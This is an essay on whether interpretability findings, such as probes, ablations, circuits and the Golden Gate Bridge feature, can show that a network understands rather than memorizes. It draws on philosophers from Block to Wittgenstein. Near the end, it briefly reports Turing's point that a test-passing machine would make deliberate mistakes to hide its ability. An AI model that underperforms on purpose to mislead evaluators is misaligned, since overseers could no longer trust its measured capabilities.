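# Using mechanistic evidence to settle whether a model understands or merely memorizes

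## Memorizing, understanding and how researchers look inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. When a network answers a question correctly, it may have memorized that answer during training, or it may have learned something that also applies to cases outside its training data. The answer alone does not show which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse-engineering the network's computations. It is harder to say if their findings can also settle whether a network understands anything, partly because philosophers and computer scientists mean different things by "understand".

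*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances for a finite set of times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements in the table.

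Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all of these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode regards the score as indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION, because its formula captures something about how the distances come about that the table contains at best implicitly. A harder test might lead them to agree. For a fall of two and a half seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table lists only whole seconds. Dr Benchmark could then prefer EQUATION too, but would still be judging by test performance.

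The two scientists disagree about whether facts about a system's internals can constitute understanding or only be evidence of it. Examiners, for example, usually treat a high mark in a law exam as a sign that the candidate understands the law, but few would say that the mark is the understanding. On a model-based account, understanding consists in a system's internal representations or algorithms, so finding the formula inside EQUATION can settle the matter. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, and finding the formula is a good reason to expect right answers at untested times. Mechanistic evidence, meaning findings about a network's weights and internal activity rather than its outputs, is therefore useful to both scientists, though Dr Benchmark can treat it only as evidence of understanding.

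### A table, a set of shortcuts or a procedure

LOOK-UP and EQUATION leave out a common case. A third system might be trained only on falls of between one and three seconds and learn the rule "twenty metres for every second, minus seventeen". Within that range its answers stay within three and a half metres of the formula's, even for times that were not in its training examples. But it answers 183 metres for a fall of ten seconds, where the formula gives 490, and minus seven metres for a fall of half a second.

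A network that gives right answers may be doing one of three things. It may be memorizing, which means producing answers from stored training cases without a procedure that covers new ones. (The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this sort, built from look-up tables, to argue that behaviour can seem intelligent without intelligence.) It may be relying on shortcuts, or heuristics, which are partial rules that work on many cases because of a correlation and fail where the correlation breaks. Or it may have a general procedure. Testing on unseen cases quickly exposes a pure look-up table, but it exposes a shortcut only if the test includes cases where the correlation breaks, and the test's writers may not know where those are.

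In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that the four language models they examined do arithmetic by combining many shortcuts, rather than by using an algorithm, such as the column method children learn at school, or recalling a memorized list of sums. For example, no single unit in Llama3-8B works out the answer to "226 − 68 =". One unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make its score the highest. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics", and it does not get every sum right.

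Memorizing is not a defect when the facts are arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays. No pattern links a person to a date, so a model has either memorized the date or has to guess. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no such statistical pressure towards error for systematic facts, such as the results of calculations. A network can reasonably memorize the capital of France, but memorizing the sum of every pair of numbers would be wasteful and would not help it add a pair it had not seen.

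Many tasks need both rules and memorized facts. A speaker of English can form "jumped" by rule but has to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) model this mixture mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A fixed rule determines the labels for a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples, the remaining fraction ε are labeled at random, and the learner isn't told which are which. The learner is scored separately on applying the rule to new inputs and on reproducing the random labels. With enough spare capacity and the right design, a single learner can do well on both. The question "does this network memorize or understand?" is therefore too coarse. Chen and colleagues recommend asking "Does S understand T?" about a specific system S and a specific target T. Being that specific helps here too, because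 one network may store birthdays in a table and use a procedure for verb endings.

### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in the experiments described below they normally stay fixed afterwards. The input, represented as numbers, passes through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The values computed along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they vary with the input.

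Today's language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write the work of one layer as a sum:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

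Attention moves and combines information between positions, so the end of a sentence can draw on its beginning. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately, and much factual recall seems to happen there. Because each part adds its output to the same stream, researchers can split the final result, at least approximately, into contributions from individual parts. At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's most probable continuation.

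To train a network, researchers use one set of examples, the training set, to adjust the weights, and they hold back another, the test set, to measure generalization: correct performance on cases not seen in training. Training reduces a measure of error in many small steps. Often it also includes weight decay, a pressure towards small weights. One common way to produce that pressure, which Farné and colleagues use for their simpler learners, is to minimize

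error on the training examples + (λ/2) × the sum of the squared weights

where λ fixes the price of large weights. This price can affect what the network learns. In their model, raising λ above zero can improve performance on the rule while damaging recall of the random labels. Weight decay also matters for grokking, a late jump from fitting only the training cases to correct answers on unseen ones.

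### Probes, interventions and circuits

Anyone who has a network's files can read off every weight and activation, but these numbers alone explain little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, remark that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function and still have no explanation of why it behaves as it does in a particular case. Interpretability researchers need ways to infer what some of the numbers do.

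One way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the network's activations. If a probe can identify whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these networks about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained on both tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When the researchers started with random ones instead, the probes' accuracy fell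 to just over 60%.

These were small networks of a type that predates the transformer, but the caution applies to other types too. Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could do it, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it. A very powerful probe, on the other hand, may learn patterns of its own from noise. Barez and colleagues describe a common safeguard, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how far the real probe outperforms it.

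To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers use interventions: they change the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or neutralizes a part of the network. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons belonging to one type of heuristic to zero, then repeated the sums to which that heuristic should apply. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, which shows that the neurons contribute to the answers. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics that apply to the same sums still worked.

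That partial drop points to a general weakness of the method. McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that after an ablation, other parts of a language model changed what they did and made up for some of the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that an ablation can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how important a part is and to misattribute what it did. A large effect is good evidence that a part matters to the behaviour, but a small effect is weak evidence that it does not.

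Activation patching is more precise because it replaces activity instead of deleting it. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the country and the network uses it in answering. The experiment does not show that only this component does so, or that it plays the same role in other sentences.

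Patching can also separate a stored answer from a procedure in the same network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) includes experiments on networks that had learned four-digit addition from examples containing some wrong answers, and had also memorized those wrong answers. The researchers took MLP activations from a copy of the network saved before memorization set in and patched them into the later one. Most of the memorized errors disappeared, and accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%. Test scores alone could have shown that the network had both memorized answers and learned to add, but not that the memorization could be removed while the ability to add remained.

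A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example completes repeated text. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". In a small two-layer transformer, two attention heads can do this. Attention heads are units that each do one piece of the attention work. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so the position of "sat" carries the information "comes after cat". At the second "cat", the later head attends to a position with that mark and copies the token there. This is a simple procedure that doesn't depend on how often "sat" followed "cat" in the training text, and it can also continue a sequence of nonsense words.

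Researchers test a claim about a circuit in two ways. They remove the circuit to check that it is necessary, in which case the behaviour suffers. To check that it is sufficient, they replace the activity everywhere else with activity from unrelated inputs and see whether the behaviour survives. Few small circuits pass both tests cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Even a higher figure may not explain how the model produces the behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit reproduced 96% of the models' performance on the sums, but that result was compatible with a lookup table, shortcuts or an algorithm. The researchers could tell which only after examining the individual neurons and what made each one respond.

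Later sections apply three criteria to networks whose internals researchers have examined in this way. Compression means replacing a long list of cases with something much shorter that still yields them, and the philosopher Wilkenfeld bases an account of understanding on it. Systematic rule use means carrying out the same operation on every case the rule covers, familiar or not. Counterfactual robustness means giving the right answers when circumstances change, including in ways that never came up in training. The philosopher James Woodward similarly ties understanding to the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different.

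## The view that understanding depends on what is inside

Dr Benchmark can fault LOOK-UP on performance alone because its table has gaps. The best argument for the model-based account uses a table with no gaps. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that uses such a table to reply sensibly to anything a person types to it for an hour, but that he thinks has no intelligence at all. If he is right, the machine's fault must lie in something other than its performance.

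### Block's table of conversations

Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so that a remark about someone's father brought a stock reply about fathers. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and offers behaviourists, who identify intelligence with ways of behaving, a better definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He specifies a capacity so that the definition still covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone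 else.

He then describes a machine that fits the definition. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. In some of them, everything the second speaker types is sensible. A large team with plenty of time could in principle list all of those, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When someone types a first sentence, it finds the conversations that open with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It continues until the hour is up.

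The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches strings of letters and copies out the next one. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If so, that capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a view Block calls psychologism. His argument is about intelligence, but one of his examples applies directly to understanding. A person who knows only English could memorize replies in Chinese and give them at the right moments without understanding a word.

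The argument depends on the judgement that the machine is unintelligent, and Block judges it so because its processing is so elementary. Other people thought of the machine's replies, so the credit for a good pun belongs to one of its programmers. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he adds in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He admits that he can't say what richer kind of processing intelligence needs, though he suggests that it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving.

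Block does not think the processing has to resemble ours. Suppose we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. Block argues that it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour. By the same reasoning, evidence that a neural network solves a problem differently from humans does not show that it fails to understand the problem.

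A behaviourist might still look for a fault in what the machine says. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. One possible fault is that the machine knows nothing of this week's news, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either. Another is that its conversations eventually run out, but the team could prepare longer ones, and no human could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. To defeat the argument in this way, a critic would need a behavioural fault that every such table must have and that no intelligent being could share.

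### Whether it matters that the machine is impossible

The main reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. By his own rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber, a computer scientist, works out how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so there are roughly 2 to the power 16.7*t* different conversations lasting *t* seconds. Allowing the table just one bit for each, the longest possible test is

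t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7

where r is the radius of the machine's store in light-seconds and α is the number of bits that fit into a store one light-second in radius. Shieber first makes the store as large as the universe and assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atom. Even then, the machine can keep going for only 37 seconds. Multiplying the radius by ten adds about half a second, because every extra second of talk multiplies the number of conversations by about 100,000. Signals also need time to cross the store, which brings the limit down to 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius and a terabit in each cubic centimetre, it is under six.

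Given these figures, no real system that can talk sensibly for five minutes is reading from a complete table. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give further reasons why language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. The models memorize some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that was not in their training data.

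However, Block's claim is about what intelligence is, and a definition can fail because of a case that never occurs. "Featherless biped" is a bad definition of a human being because a plucked chicken would satisfy it, and it would still be bad if the laws of nature made chickens impossible to pluck. In a shorter article, Shieber accepts that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that the test is still good evidence because it can reveal whether the further conditions hold, a position compatible with Block's conclusion.

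A behaviourist could instead rule out the table by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new definition includes a condition on internal processing. His reply seems right, since Shieber's calculation excludes the table only because of how the table works.

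The calculation doesn't rule out shortcuts, though. Block notes that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine might match them with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. To tell whether a system works this way, researchers may need to look inside it, and they need to know what to look for.

### Three tiers of understanding

Unlike Block, who says what does not count as intelligence, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer a positive account of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and they describe three tiers of connection that a network might contain.

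The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, connects the different ways one thing can appear. "San Francisco's most famous landmark", the Japanese name of the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it have almost nothing in common on the surface. On this account, a model has the concept if one internal feature responds to all of them. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's activations. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons, for example, form a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more active the feature is. Evidence against conceptual understanding would be that each wording had its own feature and nothing united them, that the supposed bridge feature responded just as strongly to any famous landmark, or that changing it had no relevant effect on the output.

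State-of-the-world understanding consists of links between features that reflect how things happen to be. For example, the weights of an MLP layer can turn activity along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction into activity along an "in San Francisco" direction. Beckmann and Queloz also include a dynamic form, in which a model tracks a changing situation. Othello-GPT, for instance, tracks the board during a game, though it was trained only on lists of moves.

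A stored link between a bridge and a city resembles an entry in a table, but it starts from a concept, whereas Block's entries start from a string of letters. A single link should therefore serve every way of referring to the bridge. If altering that link changed the model's answers about the bridge's location in several languages, that would support this tier, while finding a separate stored answer for each wording would count against it. Beckmann and Queloz also suggest that a feature for the year 1900 might suppress the link to San Francisco, since the bridge did not open until 1937. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

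Decoding a fact from a model's activations would not be enough to show that the model understands it. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic's example of a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A suitable classifier could still find jet streams in its calculations, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz respond that the information should also be organized so that a simple probe can read it, its structure should match that of the thing represented, and changing it should change the output as the hypothesis predicts.

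The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a compact circuit generates the right answers for a whole class of cases. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using the Fourier algorithm, which turns the numbers into angles. Researchers would have evidence of this tier if they could write down the procedure a circuit follows and show that the circuit answers new cases correctly on its own and that those answers fail without it. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found is evidence against principled understanding, at least for arithmetic in those models, because each heuristic covers only some of the sums. The circuit that completes repeated text is general enough to work on both names and nonsense, but Beckmann and Queloz regard it only as a step towards principled understanding because it does not connect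 any facts.

The tiers apply to particular tasks, not to whole models, and mechanisms of different kinds may run in parallel even on a single question.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known evidence for the lowest tier comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since replaced. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, worked from the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Training it means minimizing

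reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The second term makes the autoencoder use as few features as it can. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. It accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations it rebuilt. About 65% of its features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the features that did become active responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

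Beckmann and Queloz use this feature to illustrate three tests. The feature is sensitive if it is active when the bridge comes up. It is specific if it is strongly active only then, which distinguishes it from a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It has a causal role if changing it changes what the model does.

The evidence for sensitivity is the weakest. Templeton and colleagues fed the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every case. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. But they called the Wikipedia test a basic check and said they had struggled to measure sensitivity rigorously, partly because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept.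 Beckmann and Queloz's statement that the feature "activates reliably" goes somewhat further than this evidence.

To test specificity, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Where the feature was strongly active, the passages matched the description well. Weaker activity also occurred on passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the feature's name is misleading because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that very weak activity probably means little and that strong activity has the most effect on the output. That defence is reasonable if the model ignores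 the weak activity, but scoring passages cannot show whether it does. The researchers also chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so it is weak evidence of how specific other features are.

The researchers tested the feature's causal role by fixing it at ten times its highest observed value. The model normally said it had no physical form when asked, but after this change it claimed to be the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can control the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary conversation, because the feature had never been nearly so active without intervention.

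Another feature from the same study provides better evidence. It was active on code for functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers forced it to be active on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. When they didn't force it and the model worked through code that did involve addition, the feature was among the ten that contributed most.

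Even so, the conclusions depend on the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous ways to check whether its features faithfully capture the model's computations. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method is still disputed because autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts. The bridge feature is good evidence that the model had something that worked like a concept of the bridge, but we can infer little from it about how completely that concept covered the bridge's many descriptions.

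### Whether the structure has to be used

A causal test is necessary because a structure could be present and do nothing. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain is found to encode Newton's law of gravitation, but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. The same objection applies to the networks that encoded verb tense even though it was irrelevant to their task.

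Defenders of the model-based account can reply that a structure counts only if the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz take their version of this requirement from the philosophers Yetman and Williams. To represent something, a feature must help cause the model's robust behaviour towards that thing, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains the model's success. This excludes information that the model contains but doesn't use, and it makes interventions important because they can test whether a feature affects behaviour.

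Chen and colleagues ask whether a requirement like this brings in part of the ability-based account. It does, because "succeeds" describes performance. Weakening the requirement so that a structure need only affect behaviour would not answer the objection, because the encoded law of gravitation might affect the person's behaviour by causing some of the mistakes. The structure has to contribute to getting things right, so a system that could get nothing right would not qualify.

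But a system can understand without displaying its ability. A physicist who becomes paralysed still understands gravity, and EQUATION would still contain a working formula if someone unplugged its screen. The ability is also not sufficient for understanding, since Block's machine can converse and still lacks intelligence. The resulting hybrid account requires both an ability and the right kind of mechanism behind it. Its defenders still disagree with Dr Benchmark about whether two systems with exactly the same abilities could differ in what they understand.

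People who hold this view also have to decide how often the right mechanism must succeed for a model to count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on language models that contain a circuit for judging whether a syllogism is valid, alongside other mechanisms that respond to how plausible its content is and can override the circuit. A model told that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions than to accept an equally valid argument about fruit. The circuit affects the answers, but a person who judged arguments this way would get only partial credit for understanding logic.

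## The view that understanding is an ability

A teacher could reach the same verdict about that person by testing them on a few syllogisms, without knowing anything about brain circuits. People routinely judge one another's understanding this way. They ask for an explanation or set a new problem, and if someone recites a rule correctly but keeps misapplying it, they stop saying that the person understands it. On an ability-based account, this practice is a good guide to what understanding is, and the processes inside a person or a network matter only because they make the abilities possible.

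### Knowing how to go on

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write out the whole numbers. The teacher has him copy 0 to 9, then points out how the digits recur in the tens, and eventually the pupil continues correctly by himself. Wittgenstein says we can't state how far the pupil must get before we may say he has mastered the system. An imagined objector replies that understanding is a state from which the correct use comes, and that reaching the hundredth number is only an application of it. This is close to the model-based account. Wittgenstein suspects the objector is thinking of something like an algebraic formula, and answers that people can apply a formula in more than one way. What the pupil does with the formula is still a criterion of whether he understands. Kripke later developed a puzzle about rules from this point.

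In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an onlooker suddenly says that he can go on. The onlooker may have tried formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply continued the series. The formula could also have occurred to him without his understanding it. Wittgenstein asks why a process should be the understanding, even if it took place in every case of understanding. He remarks that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can" and "understands". He doesn't offer a theory of understanding, but Chen and colleagues note that others have extended his idea that meaning is use into the claim that understanding is use. On that view, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts.

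In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The poor player memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Ryle argues that if playing well meant first consulting the right maxim, then choosing and applying that maxim could also be done well or badly. Doing it well would require another maxim, and so on without end. At some point the player must be able to apply what he knows without consulting another maxim.

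Ryle's argument works against the view that finding a rule stored in a network is enough to show understanding. It is less effective against the model-based account of EQUATION, because EQUATION's mechanism carries out the calculation itself and needs no further rule for applying its formula.

### What our ordinary judgements show

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle points out that teachers and examiners already know how to settle everyday questions about people's intellects. If words such as "logical" and "stupid" described hidden episodes in someone's mind, onlookers could never be sure they were using the words correctly. Yet they generally use them correctly and can fix their mistakes.

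Ryle attacked the idea of a private mind that only its owner can observe. This part of his argument doesn't carry over to a network, because its weights aren't private in that sense. But people used the word "understand" competently for centuries while knowing almost nothing about neurons, and this more modest point does carry over.

A defender of the model-based account can reply that people also recognized measles by its rash long before anyone isolated the virus, even though the rash is not the disease. But a doctor who finds a measles infection without a rash still diagnoses measles, whereas few people would say that someone who kept misapplying Newton's law understood it because their brain encoded it. This judgement favours the ability-based account over a purely model-based one, but a hybrid account fits it equally well.

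Wittgenstein's remarks on reading treat people and machines differently. He imagines a pupil who learns to turn written words into sounds, at first getting a few right by accident. After enough correct words, the teacher says that the pupil can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because the change was a change in behaviour. When someone suggests that looking inside the brain would settle the matter, he asks what we know about such things. But he says that we could describe a machine built something like a pianola as beginning to read once certain parts were connected by wires. A neural network resembles both the pupil and the pianola, because it acquires its behaviour through training and researchers can examine its parts. His remarks therefore give less reason to ignore a machine's mechanism than to ignore a person's.

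### Which abilities count

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compares his test to an oral examination, which examiners have long used to find out whether someone "really understands something" or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt.

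Turing imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to it. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing takes to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A prepared commentary on the poem would not be enough to produce these answers either, because each question depends on the previous answer.

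Turing does not say that understanding consists in passing such an examination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes between treating success in the test as evidence of thought and treating some pattern of behaviour as logically sufficient for thought. Block's table of conversations is an objection to the second view. Someone who holds a purely ability-based account cannot avoid this objection by saying that the test is only evidence, and has to say which abilities are sufficient.

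Repeating facts is not enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorizes facts from a textbook and seems to understand very little. The philosopher Alison Hills lists more demanding abilities for understanding why something is so. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion when they learn that the reason holds, and can do the same in similar cases. Hills describes this as having the relationship between the reason and the result under one's control.

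Suppose someone has read that a ball dropped from twice the height takes about 1.4 times as long to land, because the distance it falls grows with the square of the time. To meet Hills's standard, they should also be able to work out that a ball dropped from three times the height takes about 1.7 times as long. If they learn that gravity is weaker on the Moon, they should conclude that the ball would take longer to fall there.

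### A table with no gaps

An ability theorist can show, without looking inside LOOK-UP, that it does not understand, by asking it about a single time missing from its table.

The case is harder when the table can hold every answer. On a twelve-hour clock there are only 144 sums, such as "ten plus four is two". One system could store all 144 answers, and another could add the two numbers and subtract twelve if the total is more than twelve. Both would get every sum right, so no test of these sums could distinguish them.

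An ability theorist could accept that the table understands everything there is to understand about these sums. An example from Wittgenstein makes this seem less strange. A pupil copies printed text into handwriting, using a table that pairs each printed letter with a handwritten one. By consulting it, the pupil shows that he is deriving one from the other, and he is missing no deeper principle. This is reasonable for alphabets and other arbitrary pairings, but clock sums do have a principle. We would normally say that someone who had only memorized the 144 answers knew the sums without understanding clock arithmetic.

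Going by Hills's list, a test of understanding should ask for more than sums. A person who understands clock arithmetic can explain why ten plus four is two, and can work out that on a thirteen-hour clock it would be one. The table can do neither, so again nobody has to inspect it to tell the two apart. But its designer could add the answers to these questions, and then the answers to the next set. If the table had an entry for every possible question up to some length, it would amount to Block's machine, and the ability theorist would have to either say that the machine understands or concede Block's point. No one could build a table that large, so a sufficiently open-ended examination would expose any real table, though a short list of standard follow-up questions might not.

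Ryle's own view suggests another response, because he didn't think correct performance was enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but he points out that we don't call it intelligent. He reserves the word for those who can, among other things, notice and correct their lapses. We might therefore ask what each system would do if somebody erased the answer to "ten plus four". The table couldn't recover it, while a person who understood clock arithmetic could work it out again. So the two differ in ability even within the 144 sums. But erasing an entry is an ablation, which requires access to the system's internals. The comparison also depends on what the experimenter removes, since the calculating system would fail on many sums if it lost the step that subtracts twelve.

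### From observed answers to a general ability

Most domains are not finite, and there the ability theorist's main difficulty is that any test is. The series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 fits n² + n − 1, but it also fits

n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

The added product is zero for each of the first five numbers, so the two formulas agree until the sixth, where the first gives 41 and the second 161. Asking for a sixth number would separate them, but another formula could match the first through the sixth number and differ at the seventh. Observed answers also don't determine how broadly to describe an ability. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system that correctly predicts falls in a vacuum understands falling objects in general, or only something narrower, such as medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

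Turing argued that behaviour can follow laws that observers fail to discover. As an example, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. But someone who had the program could work out its reply to any number.

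An ability theorist may want mechanistic evidence because it can help predict what a system can do. An engineer can estimate from a bridge's design how much weight it will bear without driving every possible lorry across it, though the bridge's strength is still a matter of how much it can bear. Similarly, a researcher who found that a system calculates the distance an object falls with the rule "twenty metres for every second, minus seventeen" would know to test it on a fall of ten seconds, even if it had done well on every fall between one and three seconds. The ability theorist would say that the wrong answer at ten seconds is what counts against the system, and that finding the rule helped the researcher choose that test.

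Researchers can sometimes guess a model's shortcut without examining its internals. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will prefer "is", so the sentence distinguishes that shortcut from the grammatical rule. Examining a model's internals can reveal shortcuts that no test writer had thought of, but tests are still needed because a general procedure found on some inputs may not produce the answers on others.

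### Competence and performance

An ability is different from a score. Millière and Buckner use cognitive scientists' distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a system does on a particular task. They regard performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn a conclusion drawn from it.

A capable system may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Turing observes that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, so a machine programmed to pass his test would make deliberate mistakes. These mistakes wouldn't show that it was unable to add. He also distinguishes errors of functioning, caused by mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, such as typing a false equation. A loose wire, for example, may stop a calculator from displaying the right answer even if its method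 is correct.

A system that lacks the ability may also pass a test. In *Philosophical Investigations*, a man who wants to seem able to read Cyrillic learns a Russian sentence by heart and says it while looking at the page. A language model can do something similar if the test questions appeared in its training text or if a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. Chen and colleagues add that a score becomes poor evidence of understanding once developers optimize a system for that score.

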